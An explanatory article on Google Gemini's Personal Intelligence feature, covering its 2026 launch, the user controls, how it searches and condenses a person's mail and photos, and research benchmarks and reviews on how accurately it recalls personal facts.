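# Personal Intelligence in Google Gemini: how it uses personal data, how well it works, and how Apple's Siri compares

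## What did Google launch on January 14, 2026?

Personal Intelligence is an optional feature of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, that lets it use a person's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and Search history to answer questions. With the feature on, a user can ask for tire recommendations without naming a car, because the make and model probably appear in their mail or photos. Google released it in the United States on January 14, 2026 as a beta, an early version that the company expected to make mistakes. It was still a beta in late November, but by then Google was offering it to eligible adults in most countries, according to the company's *Personal Intelligence* page. Apple promised a similar overhaul of its assistant Siri in 2024 and released it, as Siri AI, in September 2026.

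Google uses the name Gemini for both its assistant and the language models that run it. People use the assistant through the Gemini app, on the web or on a phone. Language models are programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets them answer questions and summarize documents. The Gemini models also run AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers in conversation. The January launch covered only the Gemini app, with AI Mode to follow "soon".

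### The announcement and its terms

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the feature on X as the answer to "a top request from our users", in a post that the Indian outlet Public TV reproduced. Josh Woodward, the vice president responsible for the Gemini app, gave the details in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026). He credited the feature with two strengths, both of which many answers need: retrieving a specific detail from, say, an email or a photo, and reasoning across several sources at once.

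At first, users needed a personal Google account in the United States and a paid subscription to Google AI Pro or Google AI Ultra. Workspace accounts, which businesses and schools manage for staff and students, did not qualify. Woodward expected the rollout to eligible subscribers to take about a week, and promised to extend the feature to the free tier and other countries "over time". Fortune (2026) reported on launch day that all users would get it within the week, apparently misreading that schedule. The gradual release probably explains why Google's *Release Notes* (2026) list the launch under January 20.

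Woodward named Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search as the four sources. In the March 2026 version of its help page for the feature, Google listed Gmail under Google Workspace, which also includes Calendar and Drive, and Search under "Search services", which also includes saved data from Maps and Shopping. The settings have one switch for each of the four groups, so a user who connects Gmail also connects Calendar and Drive.

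The same help page lists more conditions than the launch post. The user had to be 18 or over, chat in English and leave on Keep Activity, the setting under which Google saves Gemini chats to the account. Search data also required Web & App Activity, and YouTube data required YouTube History. Photos had the most requirements. The user had to turn on Face Groups, which sorts pictures by the faces in them, tell Google which face was theirs, and let Google estimate where a picture was taken if the file did not record it. Presumably Gemini can't do much with family photos unless it can tell who is in them. Even for people who met every condition, the feature did not work in spoken Live chats, in image generation or in Gems, the customized versions of Gemini that users can build.

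### The tire shop

Woodward illustrated the feature with an errand from about two weeks before the launch. He was in line at a tire shop to buy tires for his family's 2019 Honda minivan when he realized he didn't know the size, so he asked Gemini. It gave him the size and two options, one for daily driving and one for all-weather conditions, with ratings and prices for each. It also referred to the family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in Google Photos. At the counter he needed the van's license plate number, and Gemini read it from a picture in Google Photos, which saved him from walking back to the parking lot and losing his place in line. Gemini also searched his Gmail and helped him identify the van's trim level.

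Much of this needed no personal data. Woodward himself remarked that any chatbot can find the tire specifications of a known car, and ratings and prices are on the public web. The road trips, the plate and the trim came from his own data. The plate and the trim each have one right answer, found in a particular photo or email, which a user can check in seconds. Gemini also inferred from pictures of past road trips that the family should consider all-weather tires. No email or photo stated this, and a customer in line has no quick way to tell whether the inference was a good one.

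Google's own demonstration relied more on personal data. In the launch-day posts that the trade site Search Engine Roundtable collected, the suggested prompt is "Recommend tires for my car". The prompt doesn't specify the car, so Gemini must find the right vehicle in the user's mail or photos to get even the tire size. A household with two cars, or one that sold its old car last year, is a harder case than Woodward's.

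His other example relied entirely on inference. When planning a spring break trip, Gemini used the family's interests and past travel in Gmail and Photos to suggest an overnight train journey, with board games to play on the way, instead of the usual tourist stops. He is the executive in charge of the product and chose both examples, so they are good evidence of what Google wants the feature to do but not of how often it succeeds.

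### What was new

Gemini could read a user's email well before 2026. It was called Bard until February 2024. On September 19, 2023, *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) announced Bard Extensions, which gave the chatbot access to Gmail, Docs and Drive, and to public information from Maps, YouTube, Google Flights and hotel listings. A job applicant could ask Bard to find the résumé "titled June 2023" in Drive and condense it into a personal statement. A group planning a Grand Canyon trip could have Bard get the dates that suited everyone from Gmail, then look up flights, hotels and directions to the airport.

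In the Grand Canyon example, only the dates are personal. The rest is public information that any traveler would get. The example still sounds much like Personal Intelligence, and Pinsky did advertise answers that spanned several apps, but the user had to specify what to fetch and from where. Bard users could direct a question to an app by typing @ before its name, as Chrome Unboxed described at the time. Google's technical paper, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), gives tagging @Gmail to find flight details as the typical form of the older "explicit" retrieval.

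Google also developed a separate kind of personalization based on what people had told the chatbot. From November 2024, paying subscribers could ask Gemini to remember their preferences, and from February 2025 they could ask it about earlier conversations. In August 2025, Gemini began to pick up preferences from past chats without being asked, an update described in Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. For example, someone who had discussed a comic book and later asked for birthday party ideas might get a suggestion for a party themed on their favorite character. Google turned this setting on by default, unlike the app connections in Personal Intelligence.

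The closest forerunner was a March 2025 experiment. *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps* (Citron, 2025) presented a version of Gemini that could use a person's Search history. When the user picked "Personalization (experimental)" from the model menu, Gemini checked whether past searches would improve the answer. That same month, Google connected one of its experimental models to Calendar and Google Photos, among other apps.

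Most of these features existed by the end of 2025, but they were spread across different modes and menus. The January launch combined them, so users no longer had to name an app or select a special mode. Gemini now determined whether personal data would help with a request and which sources to search. Fortune similarly reported that Gemini could already retrieve information from these apps and could now reason across it. The word "proactively" in Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Can Proactively Analyze Gmail, Photos, Searches* (2026) is fair if it means that Gemini searches a user's email without being told to, but in Woodward's examples it does so only after the user asks a question.

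Google asked people who had already linked apps to Gemini to consent separately to Personal Intelligence's broader access. According to a footnote by Woodward, their old connections kept working with limited features, such as basic retrieval, until they chose to move to the new version. Once they began turning on Personal Intelligence, Google switched off the old connections and asked them to choose again which apps to connect. On its help page, Google tells users who find Workspace and Photos disconnected that it reset those settings with the launch.

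### What the user could control

Personal Intelligence was off by default. Eligible subscribers saw an invitation on Gemini's home screen, with buttons to connect all the apps, choose among them or decline. They could change their selection later in the settings. Google said that Gemini would use personal data only where it was likely to help, so answers to general questions would not normally draw on connected apps.

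When Gemini personalized an answer that the user wanted plain, the user could select "Try without personalization" to get a new one. Engadget's *Gemini can now pull context the rest of your Google apps* described a switch for turning off personalization for a whole chat as a future feature on launch day, and by March the help page listed it in the Tools menu beside the text box. With personalization off, Gemini ignores the connected apps, past chats and the user's standing instructions. The switch applies to only one chat, and Personal Intelligence is on again in the next. The chat is still saved in the user's activity, and Gemini can use it to personalize later chats.

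Users who do not want a conversation to affect later answers need to use Temporary Chat, a mode Google added in August 2025. Temporary Chats do not appear in the chat history, and Google does not use them for personalization or model training. It does keep them for up to 72 hours to respond and to process any feedback.

The main way to correct Gemini's mistakes was to tell it in ordinary language. Woodward's examples were "Remember, I prefer window seats" and "I don't like golf", the second for a parent whose photo library is full of golf courses only because a son plays there. Users could also press the thumbs-down button to report a bad answer to Google. To help users catch errors, Gemini would try to indicate which email or photo it had relied on, and users could ask if it did not. Google also aimed to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health,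 although it would discuss them if the user raised them.

To make Gemini forget a fact, the user has to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app that holds it, because Gemini can find the fact again in either place. Deleting the original email or photo also works, but the change may take days to reach Gemini.

### Reading is different from training

Woodward summarized the privacy case by saying, "we don't train our systems to learn your license plate number". This claim relies on the difference between information a language model learns in training and information it is given when it answers a question.

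The first is training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model's predictions fit the training text. Whatever the model absorbs this way stays in the parameters and can affect its answers to anyone. Reading does not change the parameters. The software gives the model a text along with the user's question, and the model uses both to produce its answer. When Woodward asked for his plate number, Gemini found the photo and read it, much as it would read a document he had uploaded. This did not make information about his van available to the model when it served the next customer. Google stated that it does not train directly on Gmail inboxes or Photos libraries, though it does train on material such as prompts and responses, after steps to filter or obscure personal details.

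A model can take only a limited amount of material into account at once. This limit, called the context window, covers the question, the conversation so far and any emails or photos the software has fetched. It is measured in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, and that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. Gemini 3, the series of models behind the January launch, has a window of one million tokens, which is 600,000 to 800,000 words, or about 1,500 pages by Google's own estimate. In February 2025, people on the free version of Gemini had 32,000 tokens, or around 50 pages.

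Gemini's context window holds the equivalent of 1,500 pages, which is ample for an errand at a tire shop if the right pages are selected. But according to Venkatachary, the emails and photos in a long-standing Google account often exceed the window "by orders of magnitude". Two orders of magnitude would mean the equivalent of 150,000 pages. Gemini therefore cannot read everything in such an account. Software instead selects and condenses a small part of it for each request, which Google calls context packing, and Gemini cannot use facts left out of that selection.

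## How does Gemini find the right facts among years of mail and photos?

A hypothetical mailbox of 50,000 emails averaging 400 tokens each would contain 20 million tokens, twenty times Gemini 3's context window, before counting any photos. If software picks out 200 of those emails, they take up 80,000 tokens, or 8% of the window. The model can read that much comfortably, but the software has to include the email that holds the answer among those 200.

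Google built a new component that Venkatachary calls the Personal Intelligence engine. In his account, Gemini determines whether a request needs personal data and, if so, uses the engine to search the user's apps. A step called context packing then reduces the results to what the model can use, and the model reasons over them to write its answer. His paper is a short overview for general readers and gives no measurements. Most evidence on how well each step works comes from researchers who tested similar techniques, or the Gemini models alone, outside Google's product.

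Venkatachary's main example is a request for restaurants near the user's hotel on an upcoming trip. Suppose the trip is to Lisbon in May, and the user stayed at a different hotel there last year.

### Deciding what to look up

Gemini has to decide whether personal data would improve its answer to a request. It needs that data to find restaurants near "my hotel", but not to name the capital of Portugal. Many requests fall between these two. The public web can answer a question about good restaurants in Lisbon, but the answer improves if Gemini knows that the user is a vegetarian. According to Google, Gemini considers the user's standing instructions and past chats when making this decision, as well as the connected apps. If it wrongly decides that none of them would help, the user gets a generic answer. If it uses them unnecessarily, the user waits longer and may get advice based on an irrelevant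 detail. Google has not said whether the Gemini model makes this decision itself or a smaller, faster program makes it first.

A language model only produces text, so it relies on other software to search a user's mail. The model writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call, such as a search for hotel bookings in May. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context window, where the model reads them and either answers or writes another request. Venkatachary describes the searches as "agentic", meaning the model chooses them as it goes instead of following a fixed script.

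For the restaurant request, he has Gemini search recent emails for the trip and look for past restaurant reservations, which show what the user likes. The flight's arrival time and any places the user has saved also matter. Some of these searches probably have to wait for others. Gemini can't look for restaurants near the hotel until it has the hotel's name or address, but it can look up old dinner reservations at any point. The restaurants themselves presumably come from public sources such as Google Maps, since the user's mail won't list new restaurants in Lisbon.

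Models are not yet very good at such searches. *SPIEval* (Ye, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests models as phone assistants on 250 tasks, with the necessary details scattered among 4,335 fictional records in 10 simulated apps. For example, when told "Call my manager", the model has to identify the manager from meeting records, get the number from the contacts app, and learn from the notes app that the user prefers video calls. An attempt counted as a success only if every detail of the final action was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 53.1% of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting, and the best model, GPT-5.5, on 57.3%.

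The researchers then removed the search step by putting all the relevant records into the prompt. The average score across models and settings rose from 35.5% to 66.8%. When they kept the search but let it return every match at once instead of five per page, the average was only 36.0%. The models were evidently writing searches that missed the right record. Every model also ran fewer searches on the tasks it failed than on those it solved. Ye and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept the first plausible record without checking for a better one. In the Lisbon example, that record could be last year's hotel.

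These scores probably understate what Gemini can do with Google's engine. The simulated apps offered only text matching, and 98.5% of the models' searches were for an exact string of characters. A search for "hotel" would have missed a guesthouse confirmation that didn't contain that word.

### Matching by meaning

Dense retrieval, one of the techniques Venkatachary names, avoids that problem by comparing meanings. A program called an embedding model converts each email into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, called an embedding. The model is trained to produce similar embeddings for texts with similar meanings. These systems normally compute the embeddings of stored items in advance. When a query arrives, they compute its embedding and look for the stored items whose embeddings are closest to it.

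The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one draws them as arrows from the same point. For a query q and an email e, the formula is:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Nearly all current systems scale their embeddings to length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the score equals the dot product.

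Embeddings of two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Gemini searches for the hotel on the upcoming Lisbon trip, and the embedding of this query is (0.6, 0.8). Its length is 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The mailbox holds three candidates:

| Email | Embedding | Dot product with the query | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's hotel confirmation | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
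| This year's booking, inside a friend's email titled "May plans" | (0, 1) | 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 | 0.8 |
| A newsletter about Lisbon | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.6 |

The email from last year's hotel ranks first because its meaning matches so well: it concerns a hotel in Lisbon and a trip that was upcoming when the hotel sent it. But whether a trip is upcoming depends on today's date, and an embedding computed from last year's text does not change after the stay. If Gemini read only the top result, it would recommend restaurants around the wrong hotel. The user might not notice, because the restaurants would be real and in the right city.

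The obvious remedy is to use the date on each email. The search of "recent emails" in Venkatachary's example suggests that the engine can filter by date or at least favor newer messages, which would push last year's stay down the list. But if a user booked in October for a trip in May, the right confirmation could also rank below seven months of newer mail. A canceled booking is even harder to handle, because the confirmation and the cancellation may both be recent, and both concern the right trip.

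The same method can work for photos, because some embedding models place pictures and text in a shared space, where a picture of a beach lies close to the word "beach". Google has not said whether the engine searches Photos this way. The engine may rely partly on the face groups and location estimates that the feature requires, which would let it find pictures of a particular child in Oklahoma without comparing embeddings.

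### What embeddings miss

Even an ideal embedding model has a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, derived one version of it in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025). They asked how many numbers an embedding needs so that, for every possible selection of k items from a collection of n, some query ranks those items above all the others. Each selected item had to outscore every other item by at least 2γ.

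The proof is geometric. With that margin, two queries that return different selections must lie at least 2γ apart. Draw a ball of radius γ around the tip of each query's arrow, and no two balls overlap. All of them fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ, so there can't be more of them than the ratio of the two volumes allows. In d dimensions, that ratio is (1 + 1/γ) to the power d. The number of possible selections, written C(n, k), therefore can't exceed it either, which gives a minimum for d:

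d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

At γ = 0.1, which the researchers treat as roughly typical, the formula gives a minimum of 543 numbers per embedding to be able to select any 200 emails from the illustrative mailbox of 50,000. The embedding models they tested used between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, which suggests that embeddings can be large enough for a personal mailbox.

Embeddings probably need more numbers than the formula's minimum. For pairs of items from a collection of 100, the formula gives a minimum of 4, but the researchers needed more than 18 even when they adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the correct answers. However, nobody needs most of the possible selections of 200 emails, and Gemini can also split a request into several narrow searches that each have to find only a message or two.

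The results of their practical test are more worrying than the theorem. They wrote 50,000 short descriptions of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?" Exactly two descriptions answered each query. The embedding models, including Google's own Gemini Embeddings, struggled to get even 20% of the right descriptions into their top 100 results. Venkatachary cites Gemini Embeddings as part of the research behind the Personal Intelligence engine.

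In a version with only 46 descriptions, even the best embedding model got fewer than 60% of the right ones into its top two. Having too few numbers per embedding can't explain that failure, because 12 are enough for those 46 descriptions when researchers fit them directly. Unfamiliar material doesn't explain it either, because a model that Weller and colleagues trained on similar examples still found less than 3% of the right descriptions in its top ten. A plausible explanation is that a single embedding blurs a text that covers many unrelated things. If so, a hotel confirmation, which has one subject, should be easier to find than a long family email that mentions the hotel in its ninth paragraph.

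BM25, an old method that ranks documents by their keywords, came close to a perfect score on the same test. But when the researchers replaced the liked items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", its score on the 46 descriptions fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than either method on the original small version, answering all 1,000 queries correctly when given all 46 descriptions to read.

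For collections much larger than that, search systems often use a fast method to find candidates and a slower model to read and reorder them. Google probably does something similar, since Venkatachary mentions the company's research on both search and dense retrieval, but he does not describe how the engine combines them.

### Packing the context window

After the searches find candidates, context packing has to condense them. Venkatachary uses the word "synthesize", which suggests the software merges details from several messages as well as shortening each one, but he gives no example.

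For the restaurant request, Gemini needs only the hotel's address, the dates, the arrival time and a note on what the user likes to eat. Those details could fit in about 100 tokens, without the confirmation email's parking directions and legal notices. Shortening an email is risky, though, because software has to do it before anyone knows which details will matter. A summary might keep the address but drop a line explaining that the booking replaces an earlier one, leaving Gemini unable to tell which of two hotels was current.

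The window could hold 2,500 of the illustrative emails, but one reason not to fill it is that irrelevant text can shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems with and without a long irrelevant input. With the extra text, the models wrote much shorter reasoning, by as much as 74% on average, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score on one set of problems fell by 15%.

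Researchers disagree about whether longer prompts by themselves make models perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reported that two small open models solved fewer problems as their prompts grew, even when they could still retrieve all the evidence. Much of the decline occurred within the first 7,000 tokens. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes that length is the cause in simple retrieval and instead blames text that competes with the right answer.

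The argument turns on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens in its context window. Each token gets a score, and the share of attention that goes to the evidence is:

share = e^s / (e^s + the sum of e^t over all other tokens)

Here s is the score of the evidence and t is the score of each other token. Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 10, among 1,000 unrelated tokens with scores of 0. Since e^10 is about 22,026, the evidence gets 22,026 / 23,026, or 96% of the attention. If one more token also scores 10, the evidence's share falls to 49%, so one convincing alternative takes more attention from the evidence than 1,000 irrelevant tokens do.

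Liu tested this by hiding sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in other text. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters found the code at least 96% of the time in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about secret codes, some of which gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, five models scored at least 97% if no other sentence gave a code for the river, and between 25% and 52% if at least one did.

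Those low scores overstate the models' weakness, because nothing in the sentences indicated which of the river's codes was correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. The models were also far smaller than Gemini. But the experiment resembles the Lisbon problem, in which two emails conflict about where the user is staying. Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before text reaches the model, and considers this more important than shortening the text. For a mailbox, that would mean dropping the old booking, or at least labeling both bookings with their dates and current status.

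The order of the packed material may matter too. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang and Huang (2026) moved a reasoning task from the end of a long prompt to the middle and found that some models did much worse. Newer models were less affected, and at 64,000 tokens, three of the four newest stayed within six percentage points of their scores for a task at the end. In prompts of 8,000 tokens, repeating the task at the end brought all nine models back to within four points. Google could easily apply this fix because its software controls where the user's question goes.

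### Reasoning over scattered facts

To answer the restaurant request, Gemini also has to combine details about the hotel, the flight and the user's tastes from different messages. It needs the hotel's address, then the restaurants nearby, then the ones this user would enjoy, and each step depends on the one before. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such demands matter, using 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question, it recorded how much evidence the answer needed, how widely that evidence was scattered, and how many dependent steps led from the evidence to the answer.

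Across four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, all three demands were associated with lower scores. Predicted scores were lower at the 75th percentile of each measure than at the 25th, by 2.1 percentage points for the amount of evidence, 1.6 for the number of steps and 1.1 for scatter, compared with 1.7 for document length. The gap between longer and shorter documents was 2.0 points when the evidence was widely scattered and 1.1 when it was close together. These differences are small, and the study shows correlations, not causes. Gemini 3.8 Flash actually scored slightly higher on questions that needed more evidence. Still, the results give some support to context packing, which can bring scattered facts together before the model reads them.

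Long chains of reasoning cause more trouble. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested models on real citations between scientific papers, with questions such as whether a path of citations connected one paper to another. The prompt contained every fact the models needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% when the path ran through 4 papers to 52% when it ran through 32. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 83% and 87% on paths of up to 16 papers, then dropped to 59% at 32. Flash's accuracy also fell from 71% to 60% as prompts grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, but with at most 100 questions per setting, that difference could be due to chance. Few personal requests need anything close to 32 steps, so the drop at that length is unlikely to affect a request about a dinner in Lisbon.

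No single email states the user's taste in food, so Gemini has to infer it from years of reservations and receipts. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of task with questions that require a model to classify many short items and then count or compare them. Gemini 3 Pro, from the model series behind the January launch, scored 90.9 out of 100 with 8,000 tokens of input, 70.6 with 64,000 and 62.4 with 128,000. The illustrative selection of 200 emails, at 80,000 tokens, falls between the last two lengths. When the researchers supplied the correct category for each item, the scores of the four models they tried rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in finding and adding up the relevant items.

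Searching for a few relevant passages did not solve the problem. Bertsch and colleagues also asked questions about transcripts of a role-playing game show, such as how many times the players rolled dice. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower with a keyword search tool and up to five steps than when it read the whole transcript. A better search tool might have narrowed the gap. But a search that returns only 10 of a user's 60 restaurant receipts can mislead Gemini about their tastes, even if all 10 are genuine. Retrieving only a few items works well for finding the hotel's address, which is in one email, but less well for identifying a habit that shows only across dozens of emails.

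Gemini also has to notice when facts have changed. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari et al., 2026) tested models on the messages and calendars of 100 invented people, with everyday chatter mixed in. Some questions were about things that had changed over time. Of the answers to these questions that were not fully correct, 81% left out a fact about the current situation. More generally, models often found relevant evidence but failed to use all of it. If the user switched hotels in April, Gemini could therefore have both bookings in its context window and still plan dinner near the first hotel.

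### Speed, depth and "Answer now"

Each additional search or round of reasoning takes time. Venkatachary describes this as a trade-off between speed and quality, which Google manages partly by skipping personalization for general questions so they get a faster answer. For personal questions, the user may see a progress label such as "Personalizing" while Gemini retrieves and reasons over their data.

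Users of the Thinking and Pro models, the slower choices in Gemini's menu, can press "Answer now" to get a quicker response. Accounts of what the button does conflict. Android Central's *Gemini is rolling out a new button* reported that it skips long reasoning without switching models, unlike the older "Skip" button, which moved users to a faster model. Woodward, the better source because he is the executive in charge of the app, wrote on X that the answer comes from 3 Flash, a lighter Gemini model, in a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds "Answer Now" Button To Gemini App* (2026).

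For personal requests, how much accuracy a quick answer loses probably depends on when the user presses the button. If Gemini has already found the Lisbon booking, a lighter model can read the address as well as a heavier one. If it has found only last year's stay, the user may have stopped Gemini just before the search that would have corrected the mistake. Google has not explained whether the button cancels searches that are still running.

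Deeper reasoning may be most useful when a model still has to decide what to search for, though the benchmarks are only a rough guide. In the phone-assistant tasks of Ye and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.7% at its lowest reasoning setting and 53.1% at its highest, and the average gain across models was 13.8 points. Tran and Saparov put every necessary fact in the prompt and found no reliable benefit from deeper reasoning for most of the models they tested. In their tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at low effort, 75% at medium and 66% at high. Deeper reasoning may therefore help more with the restaurant request than with a question about one known email.

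### What Google has not disclosed

Venkatachary names the parts of the system but leaves out most of what an engineer would need to rebuild it, including how Google indexes the data. The engine could compute and store embeddings of every email and photo in advance, which would make searches fast but require updates whenever a user deletes something. It could also use the search functions that Gmail and Photos already have. Google warns that deletions may take days to reach Gemini, which suggests that at least some of the data sits in a separate copy or index, though ordinary delays between Google's systems could also explain this.

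Google also has not published which factors the engine uses to rank its results or how it weights them. A good ranking for personal data would presumably consider the date, the sender and whether a later message cancels an earlier one, as well as similarity of meaning. Nor has Google published how many items the engine usually passes to the model, so the 200 emails in the illustration could be far too many or too few.

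The one clue about how Gemini condenses this data comes from a passage on training, where Venkatachary mentions "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that help Gemini answer prompts. An excerpt would preserve the original wording, such as the hotel's address in the Lisbon booking, while a summary or inference would include a program's interpretation of the email. An inference that the user "likes seafood restaurants" could be based on forty dinners or just one. Google has not said which program writes these notes, whether it writes them in advance or separately for each request, or whether the model can check the original email when a summary is ambiguous.

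## How often does it get the user's facts right?

Google does not appear to have published a figure for how often Personal Intelligence gets a user's facts right. Woodward wrote at the launch that the company had tested the beta "extensively" but had not eliminated mistakes. Venkatachary describes those mistakes in some detail but does not count them. *Google reveals that leading AI chatbots still fail 30% of the time* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro came first in Google's own test of general factual accuracy, with a score of 68.8%. That test did not use anyone's email or photos, so it does not measure accuracy on personal facts.

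The best substitute is a set of tests on other collections of personal records. In these tests, recent models usually answered correctly when they were given the single record that contained the fact. They did much worse when they had to combine many records or detect that something had changed.

### Errors that Google acknowledges

If a user asks for a summary of last month's activities, Gemini may leave some out. Venkatachary says the search may miss relevant items, or Gemini may draw a wrong inference from the items it has. His example also suggests a third cause, since he says Google might have information on only a fraction of the activities. A search can't find a walk that left no email, photo or calendar entry. The user can't easily tell which of these problems occurred, or even notice that one did, because an incomplete summary reads as smoothly as a complete one.

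Gemini may also mix up dates. In Venkatachary's example, it wrongly tells a user that a graduate program's application deadline has passed. The search has evidently found the right email, so the error arises after retrieval. An email from November might say only "apply by January 15", and a summary that omits the sending date would leave the year unclear. Even with the full email, the model has to compare the deadline with today's date.

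Purchases and bookings cause a third kind of error. Venkatachary writes that the model "often assumes that a transaction record equals a completed action", but he gives no rate. In his example, a user buys the first book in a series and returns it the next day, and Gemini then recommends the second. The search may have missed the return, perhaps because the refund notice gave an order number and no title. Context packing may have reduced the purchase and refund emails to "bought the first book". Or the model may have had both emails and ignored the later one.

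Models sometimes ignore a later email that updates an earlier one. In *According to Me*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 how much a person had paid for hotels on a recent trip to Portugal, and gave it both the original booking confirmation and the later invoice. The correct total was €842.97. GPT-5 relied on the outdated booking, added €408 and €445.26, and answered €853.26, about €10 too much. Better search would not have prevented the mistake, because the model already had the invoice.

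### What two users found

Johnson reviewed the feature for The Verge about a week after the launch, in *Gemini with Personal Intelligence is awfully familiar*, and concluded that it could "do the personal stuff reliably". When she asked for less familiar neighborhoods to photograph, Gemini inferred that she used to live in Seattle's Ballard neighborhood and left it off the list. It also had the correct names for her husband and child.

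Most of the errors she reported were about places. Gemini put a South Park restaurant in Georgetown, sent her to a café that did not exist in the building it named, and recommended a T-shirt shop that Google Maps listed as closed. For a bike ride, it gave her a link to a route it said it had created, but the link opened different directions. All the checking and reprompting began to feel like more work than Gemini's help was worth.

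An angel investor who writes the blog Tremendous had a worse experience. On April 2, 2026, he asked for the flight number of his trip to Tokyo later that month. Gemini's answer was a Japan Airlines flight to Narita, but he was flying United to Haneda. He did not trace the cause. Gemini may have produced a plausible airline and airport without finding his ticket, or it may have used an older or abandoned booking.

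His other two tests went well. Gemini found a photo from a family visit to Kentucky. It also listed the company founders he had emailed most a year earlier, taking about 30 seconds to do what he thought would have taken him at least half an hour. He gave the list an A+, but he had forgotten most of the people on it, so he might not have noticed if Gemini had left someone out.

These two people each tried only a handful of requests, which is too few to estimate how often the feature gets facts right. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the feature itself with many users and known correct answers.

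### Tests on real mail and photos

The closest published match to Gemini's task is ATM-Bench, which Mei and colleagues built from about four years of real personal records: 6,741 emails, 3,759 photos and 533 short videos. Five annotators wrote the questions and answers by hand, after language models had generated questions that people would rarely ask, such as how many days after a booking a stay began. A person is more likely to remember photographing a deer on a hike and ask when and where that was.

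The 1,013 questions in the main set need fewer than two records each on average. Questions in a small hard set need about six, often from different months. Numbers have to match exactly, lists can earn partial credit, and a language model grades the longer answers. The researchers tested systems that had to search the archive, and also gave models the correct records directly, which shows how many errors remain when the search is perfect.

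| System | Main set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues' search system with a small open model, March 2026 | 51.0% | 16.3% |
| The same small model, given the right records | 77.8% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the right records | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5, given the right records | 85.3% | 74.7% |

Having to search for records lowered the small model's score on the main set by 27 points, more than half of its total loss. Its top ten search results included only 69% of the necessary records. Gemini 2.5 Pro still lost 21 points when it had only the necessary records. Personal Intelligence uses newer Gemini models, which may do better.

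Search has improved since March. In *MemSteer* (Huang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a program repeatedly revised how a system stored, searched and presented the same archive. The system's score on the main set rose from 54.9% to 68.3%, close to the 71.8% that a model of the same series reached when given the right records. On the hard set it reached only 29.1%, against 46.2% with the right records. The program developed its revisions using questions generated from this one person's records, which Google presumably can't do separately for every user. The hard set had also grown from 25 questions to 31, so its March and October scores aren't strictly comparable, and each question is worth more than three percentage points.

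General-purpose agents, which choose their own searches as Gemini does, did better on the hard set than the specialized memory systems available at the time. *ATM-Bench* (Mei, 2026) reported in March that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.2, scored highest, at 39.7%. Codex processed about 15 million tokens to answer the set's few dozen questions, far more than a company would want to use to help someone waiting at an airport.

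The same results show that the task gets much harder when the relevant records are mixed with others. A small open model scored 40.1% on the hard set when it received only the relevant photos, videos and emails. Its score fell to 25.4% when the researchers added other records to bring the total to 25, and to 10.9% when the total was 100. Larger models probably lose less accuracy, but context packing still has to avoid including many irrelevant records.

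Unlike a real Google account, ATM-Bench has no Search or YouTube history. Its emails are also probably easier to search than real ones, because the researchers protected privacy by having a language model rewrite each email in at most five sentences. Only about 0.3% of the questions have "I don't know" as the right answer, so the scores barely measure how often a model invents a fact missing from the archive. On their project page, *Multimodal Memory Puzzles*, the researchers give the example of a user who asks which wine they ordered at a restaurant when the records show only the food. The investor's flight may have been a similar case, if the search failed to find his ticket.

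### Photos without captions

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memories and Beyond*, tested Gemini 3 Flash, a more recent model, on the photo and video archives of seven real people. The archives hold 2,508 items taken between 2018 and 2025, and the researchers wrote 1,629 questions about them, some on facts and others on habits and preferences. The model answered 82.6% of the factual questions correctly when given a person's whole history at once, about 123,000 tokens. It scored 85.6% when given only the relevant records, so the extra material reduced its accuracy only slightly.

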